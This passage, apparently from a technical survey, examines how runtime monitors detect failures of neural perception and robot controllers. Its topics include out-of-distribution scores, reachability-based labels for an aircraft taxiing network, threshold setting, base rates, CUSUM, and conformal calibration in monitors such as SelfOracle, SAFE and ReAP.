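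Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors, including Mahalanobis distance, a box monitor, softmax confidence and the energy score. Ranking them by how well they detected unusual images gave a different order from ranking them by how well they detected errors. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it had no such lead in detecting unusual images. An engineer who chose a monitor by how well it detects unusual images could therefore pick the wrong one. For monitors that need a threshold, the researchers used the best threshold for each test, so the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to choose one in advance.

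"Unusual" also has no clear definition. Brightening CIFAR10 images in steps lowered the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. If a test counts the first step as out-of-distribution, it penalises a monitor for accepting images that the network mostly gets right.

### Scores that measure something else

Real OOD detectors are far from perfect, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common ones must remain so, because they rely on a network that learned a different task. A classifier learns to tell its own classes apart, and its training does not require it to recognise that an image belongs to none of them.

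Scores that compare activations, such as Mahalanobis distance, can miss unfamiliar inputs. In one experiment, a network trained to 95% accuracy on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that tell cats from dogs, so the dogs produced almost the same activations as the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

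The researchers trained a linear classifier on activations from both familiar and unusual images to see how much a better distance measure could help. A real monitor never has activations from the unusual images in advance. They call the classifier's remaining error "irreducible", which is a little strong because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images.

Activations that vary for irrelevant reasons cause further errors. Keeping only the directions that best separated familiar from unusual images raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection of unusual images made detection worse on others, so engineers would have to know what kind of unusual image to expect in order to choose the directions.

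A classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar image if more than one of its classes fits. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and networks are less certain about them. Scores based on the network's output separated these photographs from pictures of things outside ImageNet's classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Networks can also be confident on unusual inputs. Networks trained on ImageNet were about as confident on pictures of striped textures, which match none of their classes, as on familiar photographs. A softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unusual ones, on average across 14 networks and three collections of unusual images.

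The researchers found the same pattern in a language model trained on a wide range of writing to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, about 95% of examples based on image captions passed as familiar. But these examples involve the same task, so the model may have been right on most of them, and a monitor meant to detect errors would then be right to pass those.

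### Larger models, more data and outlier training

Li and colleagues then test the usual remedies and find that error falls slowly as models grow. The largest vision network they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% "irreducible" error when the unusual photographs resembled ImageNet's.

More training data can make some scores worse at detecting unusual inputs. With enough familiar data, the copies in an ensemble could come to agree even on images unlike any they were trained on. A similar effect appeared in an experiment with a classifier that averages over many plausible settings of its last layer. The classifier learned to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting unusual images as its training set grew.

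Outlier training adds a second term to the training objective, which pushes the network towards maximum uncertainty on a chosen set of unusual images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}}\,\ell\big(f(x),y\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}}\,\ell\big(f(x'),y_u\big)$$

Here $\ell$ penalises a wrong prediction, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{in}}$ is the ordinary training data, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{out}}$ is the set of outliers, $y_u$ gives every class the same probability, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. Training with this loss improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar objects, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers.

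It also reduced the network's accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of familiar objects. If it made a network used on a taxiway less accurate under an overcast sky, the harm would outweigh the benefit.

Adding an explicit "none of these" class worked only when the outliers in training resembled the ones the network saw later. One network was trained to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of these". It did well at putting bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice.

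A monitor can also model the training data directly, without using the classifier. Li and colleagues show the difficulty with an example in which each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of 0 for familiar inputs or 2 for unusual ones. A monitor that uses the exact familiar distribution and treats improbable values as suspicious has an AUROC of about 0.86. A monitor that treats higher values as more suspicious reaches 0.92. The first monitor does worse because it also gives high scores to values such as −2.5, which are rare but far more likely to be familiar than unusual. The second does better only because its designer knew that unusual values would tend to be higher.

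The same weakness may affect monitors that rebuild the image, such as autoencoders. An image generator trained on ImageNet often accurately rebuilt noisy pictures from a collection of textures that wasn't in its training data.

Most of these experiments use classifiers, so the numbers don't carry over to a network that outputs distances. They also measure how well unfamiliar images are detected, rather than errors. A classifier that is uncertain about a photograph with several objects may well be wrong, and an alarm would then be useful. But confidence on striped textures is a problem for both tasks, because every answer the network can give is wrong.

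### When unfamiliarity is a useful warning

Even if unusual inputs are only a rough proxy for network errors, detecting them can still be useful, because many out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors need only normal data. Engineers often lack recordings of failures, since producing them could endanger the robot and its surroundings. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for general-purpose robot controllers, cites an earlier comparison called FAIL-Detect in which the two best methods were learned OOD scores.

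The formula for $C$ implies that results will be good when the network is wrong on nearly all unusual inputs and rarely wrong on familiar ones. Snow that hides the centreline meets the first condition, but thin cloud doesn't.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested how well monitors detect classifier errors under many kinds of change. They measured the error rate among the images each monitor passed, averaged over all thresholds. In one test, the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes, such as a kind of ape absent from the training data. Softmax confidence did better than Mahalanobis distance, with an average error rate of 10.5% compared with 15.9%.

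The order reversed when a classifier of house numbers also received pictures of animals and vehicles, with 4.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 5.3% for softmax. Across the whole benchmark, no method consistently beat softmax-based confidence. OOD methods had a general advantage only when the unusual images came from an entirely different context.

Studies of medical images found similar results. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that methods known for better OOD detection didn't necessarily detect more errors on familiar images. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024), networks that outline organs and tumours did well on some scans from changed conditions and failed on several familiar ones.

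Newer results on robots are also modest. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tests five OOD scores on a general-purpose robot controller that succeeded in 40.3% of runs. The scores had a balanced accuracy of 0.54 to 0.64 on familiar tasks and 0.55 to 0.70 on new ones (chance is 0.5). *PREFAIL* (2026) reports that OOD methods also tend to flag runs as failures too early. One reason may be that a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, which is also the reason for the two-signal rule in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*.

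### From wrong estimates to failed runs

A classifier's output is either right or wrong, but the taxiing network estimates a distance, so someone has to decide how many metres of error count as wrong. No single figure suits every position. Suppose the aircraft is 6 metres to the right of the centreline and the network outputs 3. Despite the 3-metre error, the steering formula still turns the aircraft left, and later images give it more chances to correct. If the aircraft is instead 9 metres to the right, pointing towards a pavement edge 10 metres from the centreline, and the network outputs 8.5, the error is only half a metre. But the turn is slightly too weak, and the aircraft may leave the pavement.

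Gupta and colleagues therefore labelled each image by what would happen next. They computed a backward reachable tube, which is the set of states from which the aircraft, steered by its own network, leaves the runway within a fixed time. A state consists of the cross-track error $p_x$, the position along the runway $p_y$ and the heading error $\theta$. It changes according to

$$\dot{p}_x = v\sin\theta, \qquad \dot{p}_y = v\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{\theta} = u$$

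where $v$ is the speed, 5 metres per second, and $u$ is the controller's steering command. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to the runway edge, counted as negative once the aircraft is off the runway. The value of a state is the smallest margin on the path that starts there:

$$V(x,t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} l\big(\zeta_x(\tau)\big)$$

Here $\zeta_x(\tau)$ is the aircraft's state at time $\tau$ and $T$ is the end of the period. If $V \le 0$, the aircraft reaches the edge at some point, so the state belongs to the tube.

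Simulating every path separately would be slow. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate about 70 days for a million paths. The faster method works backwards from $T$, when the value is just the current margin. One short step $\Delta t$ earlier, the value is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the state that the aircraft reaches next:

$$V(x,t) \approx \min\big\{\, l(x),\; V\big(x + f(x,u)\,\Delta t,\; t+\Delta t\big)\big\}$$

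where $f(x,u)$ stands for the three equations of motion. As the steps shrink, this becomes a differential equation that standard software can solve.

The calculation requires the steering command at every state, but no formula gives the image the camera would record there. Gupta and colleagues therefore placed a 101 × 101 × 101 grid over the states, rendered the camera image at each grid point in a flight simulator, and ran it through the controller. They computed twelve tubes, one for each combination of three runways, morning or night, and clear or overcast skies. They used these tubes to label the monitor's training images. In operation, the monitor receives only the image.

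The labels depend on how many seconds the tubes cover. Suppose the aircraft points 10 degrees outwards and the network's error means it does not correct this (illustrative figures). The aircraft drifts sideways at 5 × sin 10° = 0.87 metres per second. Starting at 8 metres, it reaches an edge at 10 metres after 2.3 seconds, so the starting state is in the tube. Starting at 2 metres, it takes 9.2 seconds. The tubes covered only 8 seconds, so the label would be "safe". The 2024 version covers 10 seconds and would label the same state unsafe.

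### What the system-level labels gained

Gupta and colleagues compared the tubes with labels based on the size of the network's error. The two disagreed because large errors can be harmless and small ones fatal, and changing the error threshold didn't remove the mismatch. They report the same problem in a monitor trained on the error labels.

An ensemble of five networks also performed poorly. The networks gave similar wrong estimates in one region of states, and their estimates differed in a central region where the aircraft was safe. The 2024 paper adds SCOD, a method that uses how the network's output depends on its weights to estimate how much an input differs from the training data. SCOD missed many of the dangerous states on one side of the runway.

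The monitor trained on tube labels also learned some distinctions that depend on the controller. It flagged one view of the runway by day but passed the same view at night, when lights along the centreline helped the network estimate the aircraft's position. An unfamiliarity score doesn't measure how well the network estimates position, so it gives no reason to treat the night image as safer.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that their monitor caught 98.0% of dangerous images and classified 94.3% of all images correctly at the default threshold. They tested it on evening images, which were absent from training. At one new airport, it caught over 99% of dangerous images but classified only 82% to 85% of all images correctly, so most of its mistakes there were false alarms. The paper compares the monitor with other methods using maps and doesn't give their catch rates, so the size of the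 improvement is unclear.

The high catch rates probably overstate how well the monitor detects perception failures. Some states in the tube are so close to the edge that no steering could save the aircraft, even if the network reads the image correctly. A monitor can catch these cases just by learning to flag images in which the edge looks near.

The labels also apply only to the controller, speed and simulated conditions used to compute them. After retraining the network, engineers would have to recompute the tubes, which took about 15 hours in the 2024 version, mostly to render images and run them through the network.

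## Is a threshold on the monitor's score enough?

Any monitor needs a threshold score at which the supervisor brakes the aircraft, and someone usually has to choose it without having seen the failures the monitor is meant to catch. SelfOracle, the autoencoder monitor from the driving comparison above, is a useful example because its design includes a complete rule for setting this threshold.

### How SelfOracle sets its threshold

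Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, designed SelfOracle for simulated cars that steer from camera images. They drove ten laps on each of three tracks in good conditions and trained an autoencoder on the roughly 125,000 images. The score is again the mean squared error of the rebuilt image. If each pixel's error roughly follows a bell curve, the sum of the squares roughly follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers:

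$$f(s) = \frac{\beta^{\alpha}}{\Gamma(\alpha)}\, s^{\alpha-1} e^{-\beta s}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $\alpha$ sets the curve's shape, $\beta$ sets its scale, and the fraction in front makes the total probability 1. The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the scores from normal driving. They then pick an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ and set the threshold at the score that the fitted curve exceeds with that probability:

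$$\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$$

where $F(s)$ is the probability of a score of at most $s$. In the paper's example $\alpha = 15$ and $\beta = 392$, so the average score is 15/392 = 0.038. Accepting false alarms on 5% of normal images puts the threshold at 0.056, and accepting 1% puts it at 0.065. During driving, SelfOracle averages the most recent scores, so that one odd image has little effect, and raises an alarm when the average passes $\theta$.

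The test used 72 simulated drives with three driving networks, in normal weather and in seven mixtures of darkness, rain, snow and fog. An alarm counted as a catch only if it came in a three-second stretch that ended more than four seconds before a crash or a departure from the road. At the 5% setting, the best autoencoder caught 77% of 526 failures and raised false alarms in 4.6% of the stretches of normal driving. In changed conditions, it raised false alarms in 11.9% of the harmless stretches, and only 28% of its alarms were correct. At the 1% setting, it caught 56% of the failures, with false-alarm rates of 0.2% in normal driving and 5.2% in changed conditions. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1%, but the results give 77% only for the 5% setting.

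The close match between the 5% target and the 4.6% result is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the target applies to single images and the test counts stretches of 30 images. If scores varied independently from image to image, about 79% of the stretches would contain at least one score above the threshold. Smoothing and the similarity of neighbouring images probably explain why the result was much lower, but the gamma calculation doesn't account for them.

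The introduction also reports warnings up to six seconds ahead. To the researchers' surprise, performance barely fell when they required earlier warnings. They suggest the tracks may partly explain this, because the weather worsened gradually and the images were already unusual well before a crash.

In the later test by Grewal and colleagues, SelfOracle's catch rate fell from 94% one second before the failure to 79% at two seconds and 64% at three. For faulty driving networks in sunshine, it fell from 82% to 41%. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) adapted the idea to Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and gave the autoencoder the messages that pass between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. On a simulated highway where other cars cut in, with a target false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor flagged only 11% of the moments in the last three seconds before a collision.

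### When failures are rare

These tests contained many failures by design, but a controller fit for use should fail rarely. Suppose the taxiing controller fails on 100 of 100,000 runs, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the good runs (illustrative figures). It catches 90 failures and misses 10. It also stops 4,995 of the 99,900 good runs, so only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or 1.8%, are real. In general, if the controller fails on a share $\pi$ of runs, and the monitor has catch rate $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then

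$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. Whether it is acceptable for only 1.8% of alarms to be real depends on the fallback. An airport might tolerate thousands of brief slowdowns to prevent 90 accidents, but it probably wouldn't tolerate thousands of aircraft halted on a taxiway.

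The requirement is stricter still when the monitor checks every image. As an illustration, a ten-minute taxi at 25 images a second produces 15,000 images. To raise a false alarm in only one of 100 such runs, the monitor could flag only about one normal image in 1.5 million. SelfOracle was trained on about 125,000 images, so a threshold that high would depend on the shape of the gamma curve far beyond most of the data. In its evaluation, the catch rate also approached zero below the 1% setting.

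Tests on real driving recordings show the same difficulty. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a monitor for each of four networks that plan a car's path from sensor data. The monitors predicted whether the planned path would hit something, with an AUROC of about 0.90. At one false alarm every two minutes, they detected only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, they detected 71% to 84%.

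The car didn't follow the planners' plans in this test. The researchers only compared the plans with recorded traffic. Failures were common, with the planners entering a new dangerous episode every 26 to 45 seconds. The researchers had 50 minutes of test driving, which is too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

*BATON* (2026), a benchmark that includes predicting when drivers will take over from a driver-assistance system, does report results at that rate, and its best model predicted 28% of takeovers. Drivers also take over for reasons other than a failure, so the figure doesn't measure how many silent failures a monitor would catch.

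### Why a good ROC curve doesn't supply a threshold

The AUROC summarises all thresholds, including those that would stop half of all aircraft. When failures are rare, the only part of the ROC curve that matters is the far left, where there are very few false alarms, and this part contributes almost nothing to the total area.

To choose a threshold, engineers also need to know how often the controller fails and what each kind of mistake costs. If a miss costs $C_{\text{miss}}$ and a false alarm costs $C_{\text{false}}$, an alarm at score $s$ is worthwhile when

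$$\frac{p(s \mid \text{failure})}{p(s \mid \text{correct})} > \frac{(1-\pi)\, C_{\text{false}}}{\pi\, C_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the share of failures $\pi$ is 1 in 1,000 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor should then raise an alarm only at scores at least about ten times as likely in a failure as in correct operation. If failures become ten times as frequent in winter, the required ratio falls to about one, so the best threshold changes even though the ROC curve may stay the same.

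A monitor with a high AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored the internal activations of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot controller. When a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, their best monitor distinguished the steps just before a failure from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. They then set the threshold so that 95% of steps with normal images scored below it. The monitor still raised an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run with normal images.

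Some of those warnings may have been justified, since the robot failed in 43 of 100 runs with normal images. But the AUROC is probably too high, because the researchers trained and tested the monitor on the same tasks and starting positions.

### Choosing a threshold for an unknown threat

To set a threshold that balances misses against false alarms, engineers need examples of the controller being wrong, but they rarely have examples of the failures that matter most. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) measured how much this lack of examples harms monitoring in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*. Their set-up resembled that of Guérin and colleagues, with three image collections, two network designs and nine sets of unusual images, or "threats", for each collection. They built 24 monitors by combining each collection and network design with each of four scores (Mahalanobis distance, boxes,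 softmax confidence and energy), and tested each monitor against nine threats.

For each test, the researchers chose the threshold using one of four sets of images: familiar images alone, or familiar images plus examples of the threat used in the test, the eight other threats, or all nine. They knew where the network was wrong on these images, so they could search for the threshold that gave the best result.

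The results depended on how "best" was defined. The researchers first used the F1 score, a common average of the catch rate and the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 trials, the resulting threshold rejected every test image. They then tried two alternatives. Balanced F1 is the F1 score computed after repeating the rarer kind of case until the set is roughly balanced. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the catch rate and the share of correct outputs that pass. Balanced F1 generally caught more errors, and the g-mean caused fewer false alarms.

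Tuning on the threat used in the test gave the best results overall. When that threat wasn't known, tuning on familiar images alone with the g-mean did at least as well as tuning on any set that included other threats. Tuning on all nine threats, including the right one, did no better than tuning on the other eight, apparently because those eight diluted its effect.

The table shows one of the paper's examples, in which a Mahalanobis monitor looks for errors on pictures altered to fool the network. The AUROC is 0.848 in every cell because only the threshold changes.

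| Images used to choose the threshold | Balanced F1: errors caught | Balanced F1: correct outputs rejected | G-mean: errors caught | G-mean: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 97% | 45% | 91% | 32% |
| Familiar and the tested threat | 91% | 32% | 88% | 29% |
| Familiar and eight other threats | 94% | 35% | 61% | 16% |

The researchers picked this example because the differences were large. The figure is 61% because the other threats include strange-looking pictures that the network still gets right. These pictures have high scores, and setting the threshold by g-mean raises it so that they pass.

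None of these thresholds would suit a taxiing aircraft, since even the most lenient one rejects 16% of correct outputs. The g-mean gives the catch rate and the pass rate equal weight, however rare failures are. Tuning on the right threat is also a problem in practice, because engineers who have pictures of fog on the taxiway would normally use them to retrain the network, as Dang and colleagues point out. A monitor is therefore most needed for threats that nobody has pictures of.

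Even without a new threat, a threshold chosen from limited data is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) treats this as a separate source of error and suggests choosing the threshold again on many random resamples of the data to see how much it varies. Cheng and colleagues used 25 simulated highway runs to set thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5% and 1%, then tested them on 75 more runs of the same kind. The published catch rates and shares of correct alarms imply actual false-alarm rates of about 7% and almost 2%, which suggests that the error can be large.

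When conditions change, updating the threshold may not be enough either. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies a fast model that decides which possible power-grid faults can skip a full check. It concludes that neither a threshold calibrated on past cases nor one adjusted after each outcome guarantees safety under such a change. Its method instead checks a fresh sample of current cases. The guarantees for calibrated thresholds require calibration and deployment cases to be exchangeable.

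### Adding up evidence over time

A failure that lasts many images leaves more evidence than any single image contains. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, collects it by adding up the amounts by which the scores exceed an allowance $k$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit $h$. Engineers set $k$ between the typical score in normal operation and the typical score in a failure. In the following illustrative example, $k = 5$ and $h = 3.5$. A flash of sunlight affects image 2, and a lasting failure starts at image 5.

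| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_t$ | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Sum $S_t$ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A single-image threshold of 6.5 would raise a false alarm at the flash and then miss the failure. CUSUM raises no alarm at the flash and raises one at image 8, the fourth image of the failure. Its sum also returns to zero while scores stay low, so unlike STAC's running total, it doesn't grow simply because a run lasts longer.

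The gain can be large when an operator tolerates very few false alarms. As an illustration, suppose scores are independent with a standard deviation of 1, and their mean is 0 while the controller works and 1 after it fails. The AUROC is then a mediocre 0.76. Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm in ten hours, or 900,000 images. A single-image threshold then has to be about 4.7, and after a failure a score takes about seven minutes on average to exceed it. By a standard approximation, CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 11.9$ has the same false-alarm rate and detects the failure after about 24 images, or one second.

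In that second the aircraft rolls 5 metres, and if it points 10 degrees outwards, it moves about 0.9 metres towards the edge. Whether the alarm still comes in time depends on how close the edge is and how quickly the fallback works. A higher limit $h$ reduces false alarms further but lengthens the delay.

Real scores are also far from independent. If glare from the sun blinds the camera for a second, 25 images in a row get high scores for the same reason, and CUSUM adds them up as if each were new evidence. Engineers therefore need to set $h$ using whole recorded runs, and the gain will be smaller in practice than in this calculation.

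A simpler rule is to raise an alarm only after several suspicious readings in a row. Cheng and colleagues tested this at a simulated road junction with FusionMonitor, which they trained on recorded collisions. Their percentages imply that an alarm on any single reading caught 98 of 99 collisions but also stopped 26 of 33 safe runs. Requiring three readings in a row caught 91 collisions and stopped 18 safe runs. At 20 readings a second, the rule adds only a tenth of a second of delay, so the main drawback in this case was missing seven more collisions.

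### Badly placed thresholds and overlapping scores

A threshold supervisor may miss many failures because the threshold is in the wrong place or because the score does not separate failures from correct operation. Engineers can correct a badly placed threshold, as in one version of SelfOracle that uses an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, to predict each image from the ones before. Its AUROC was 0.915, close to the best autoencoder's 0.924, but at the 5% setting it caught 9.8% of failures, while the autoencoder caught 77%.

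It also raised no false alarms in normal driving, where the setting should have produced a false alarm rate of about 5%. The fitted gamma curve had evidently put the threshold too high. Engineers could notice this from normal driving alone, and lowering the threshold would probably catch many more failures.

The autoencoder in the highway test of Cheng and colleagues gave safe and dangerous moments largely the same scores, with an AUROC of 0.58. At the 5% setting, it raised an alarm in 24 of the 25 runs that ended in a collision, but also in all 50 safe runs. At the 1% setting, with three readings in a row required for an alarm, it caught only 4 of the 25 collisions and still raised an alarm in 21 of the 50 safe runs. If the two sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width with this AUROC, a threshold that caught 90% of dangerous moments would also flag about 84% of safe ones.

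Moving the threshold only trades misses for false alarms here, so the engineers need a better score. FusionMonitor reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the same highway runs and flagged 49% of dangerous moments at the 5% setting, compared with 11% for the autoencoder. But its scores for safe and dangerous moments still overlapped considerably, and it raised an alarm in 42 of the 50 safe runs.

CUSUM can separate overlapping scores over time, but only if a failure raises the average score. If the taxiing aircraft follows a painted side strip that produces the same scores as the centreline, no threshold can separate the two cases, and the running sum will behave as it does in normal operation however long the aircraft follows the strip.

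## Can calibration guarantee that failures are caught?

Setting a threshold by fitting a curve or searching for the best result on test data gives no guarantee about the next run. Conformal prediction is a way to set thresholds with such a guarantee. It works for any monitor, good or bad, and requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed. Many recent robot monitors use it, but the guarantee is narrower than it may seem.

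### Ranking the scores of past runs

Suppose engineers have recorded 99 successful taxi runs and want the monitor to raise a false alarm on at most 5% of future successful runs. They take the highest anomaly score from each run, sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest, and use the 95th as the threshold. On a new run, the monitor raises an alarm if the score rises above this threshold.

To see why this works, add the new run to the list, which makes 100 runs. If the new run is also successful and nothing sets it apart from the others, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it lands in places 96 to 100, and the chance of that is 5 in 100. In general, with $n$ successful runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

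$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. SelfOracle's threshold was badly off in one version because the scores didn't follow the fitted gamma curve. That can't happen here, because the argument uses only the order of the scores.

For a 5% target, the method needs at least 19 successful runs to set a usable threshold. With exactly 19, the threshold is the highest score. With 18, the threshold would be the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the only way to guarantee the target is never to raise an alarm.

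The assumption that nothing sets the new run apart is called exchangeability. It means that the joint probability of the 100 scores doesn't depend on their order. Independent runs under the same conditions satisfy it. Successive images within a run don't, because the score may drift during the run, so the engineers rank whole runs. A snowy January run added to 99 summer runs also violates it. If snow raises the score, the January run's chance of ranking in the top five is far above 5%.

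Even when the assumption holds, the 5% is an average over possible sets of 99 runs, each of which would give a different threshold. If the runs are independent, about one set in twenty gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 9%. The 5% is also an average over conditions. If half of all runs are in rain, the monitor could raise false alarms on 10% of the rainy runs and none of the dry ones, and still meet the target.

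### Why a bound on false alarms doesn't cover misses

All 99 runs in the example were successful, so the ranking argument applies only to new successful runs. A failed run may have any score. Suppose a monitor ignores the camera and draws a random number as its score at the start of each run. If engineers calibrate it in the same way, it will raise a false alarm on 5% of successful runs, as intended, but it will also miss 95% of failures.

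Engineers can bound misses with the same argument if they rank failed runs instead. Suppose they have recorded $m$ failures and the monitor raises an alarm at the lowest of their scores or anything higher. If a new failure is exchangeable with the recorded ones, the monitor misses it only when its score is the lowest of all $m+1$, so

$$P(\text{miss}) = \frac{1}{m+1}$$

This is the lowest average miss rate that $m$ failures can guarantee, unless the monitor raises an alarm on every run. Nineteen recorded failures are enough to guarantee 5%, 99 are enough for 1%, and 9,999 are enough for 0.01%. Engineers need more data to bound the miss rate of one particular threshold. To be 95% confident that the threshold they have set misses at most 5% of failures, they need 59 independent failures instead of 19.

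These numbers are harder to reach when the controller fails less often. If the taxiing aircraft fails once in 1,000 runs (an illustrative rate), recording 19 failures takes about 19,000 runs. Engineers can produce failures faster in a simulator or by covering the centreline with dirt, but then the bound holds for real failures only if they are exchangeable with the ones produced this way.

A threshold set this way can also cause any number of false alarms, because calibration can't separate the scores of failures and good runs where they overlap. Suppose that in one of the 19 recorded failures the aircraft smoothly followed a painted side strip, and the monitor's highest score was typical of a good run. That failure then determines the threshold, and the monitor stops about half of all good runs. Engineers could use the second-lowest failure score instead, but this doubles the guaranteed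 limit on the miss rate to 10%.

### Thresholds that vary over a run

Normal scores often depend on what the controller is doing. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) note in *ReAP* that a robot arm's normal scores can differ when it moves freely, touches an object, grasps it or puts it down. A threshold set above the normal scores for grasping may be too high to detect trouble during free movement.

Setting the threshold at a separate 95th percentile for each moment of the run can stop far more than 5% of successful runs, because a successful run counts as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold even once. If a run had ten stages, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop about 40% of successful runs.

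Functional conformal prediction solves this by ranking whole curves. Engineers split the successful runs into two groups. From the first group they compute the mean score $\mu_t$ at each time $t$ and a width $w_t$, which is larger at times when the scores of successful runs vary more. Each run $i$ in the second group then gets a single number, its largest upward deviation measured in widths:

$$R_i = \max_t \frac{s_{i,t} - \mu_t}{w_t}$$

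Here $s_{i,t}$ is the run's score at time $t$. Since each run is again a single number, engineers can rank the runs as before and pick the value $q$ that matches the target. The threshold at time $t$ is

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\,w_t$$

Suppose the taxiing aircraft's mean score is 2 on a straight and 5 in a turn, with widths of 0.5 and 2, and $q$ is 1.6. The thresholds are then 2.8 and 8.2, so a score of 4 triggers an alarm on the straight but not in the turn.

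Liu and colleagues tried both approaches on a monitor for OpenVLA, the general-purpose robot controller. Separate percentiles gave a balanced accuracy of 0.62, and the functional method gave 0.74. The percentiles produced earlier alarms on failed runs, after 15% of the run on average instead of 45%, but also caused more false alarms.

The researchers acknowledge that their version has no strict guarantee, because they use an ordinary percentile without the $n+1$ correction. Their handling of time weakens the argument further. They rescale every calibration run to the same length before comparing scores, but a new run's length isn't known in advance, so the monitor uses the average length of the calibration runs. It therefore computes the new run's deviation slightly differently, and the new run is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

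### FAIL-Detect, SAFE and ReAP

Three recent robot monitors set their thresholds using successful runs in this way but learn their scores from different data. FAIL-Detect (2025) is meant for engineers who have no recordings of failures. One of its scores, LogpZO, measures how far the robot's situation differs from those in successful runs.

*SAFE* also learns from failures. It monitors vision-language-action models, general-purpose controllers that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. *SAFE* finds that the internal features of these models contain information about success and failure that is similar across tasks, so it trains a probe, a small network that turns these features into a single number for how likely the run is to fail. In tests with three controllers on tasks absent from the probe's training, *SAFE* reports better detection than earlier methods and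 the best trade-off between accuracy and speed.

SAFE sets its alarm threshold using only successful runs, although its probe learns from failed ones. If runs are exchangeable, the chance of any alarm during a successful run is at most $\alpha$. Training on failures should improve the probe's score, but it doesn't bound the chance of missing a failure.

ReAP, the newest of the three, adds a forecast. Its detector network learns from images of successful and failed runs to score how close the current scene is to failure. The training labels are 0 throughout a successful run and rise evenly from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark when the failure began. A predictor network takes the detector's features and the controller's proposed actions and estimates what the features will be after those actions. The detector's last layer turns the estimated features into a second score. The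 monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its own threshold, so it can flag a bad action before the robot carries it out.

Liu and colleagues compared all three approaches in simulation, on ten household tasks (LIBERO-10) and on sets of eight tasks for two-armed robots (RoboTwin). The table shows balanced accuracy, averaged over target false-alarm rates from 5% to 25%.

| Controller and tasks | FAIL-Detect's LogpZO | SAFE | ReAP |
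|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.531 | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO-10 | 0.862 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, RoboTwin | 0.775 | 0.668 | 0.785 |
| Fast-WAM, RoboTwin | 0.561 | 0.559 | 0.779 |

With $\pi_0$, the score learned without failures did as well as the other two, but with OpenVLA and Fast-WAM it was little better than guessing. The comparison somewhat disadvantages SAFE, because Liu and colleagues retrained its probe with their own rising labels. With its original labels, SAFE had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 for OpenVLA, higher than ReAP's. But its alarms came after 93% of the run on average (counting a missed failure as 100%), which may be too late for a fallback to help.

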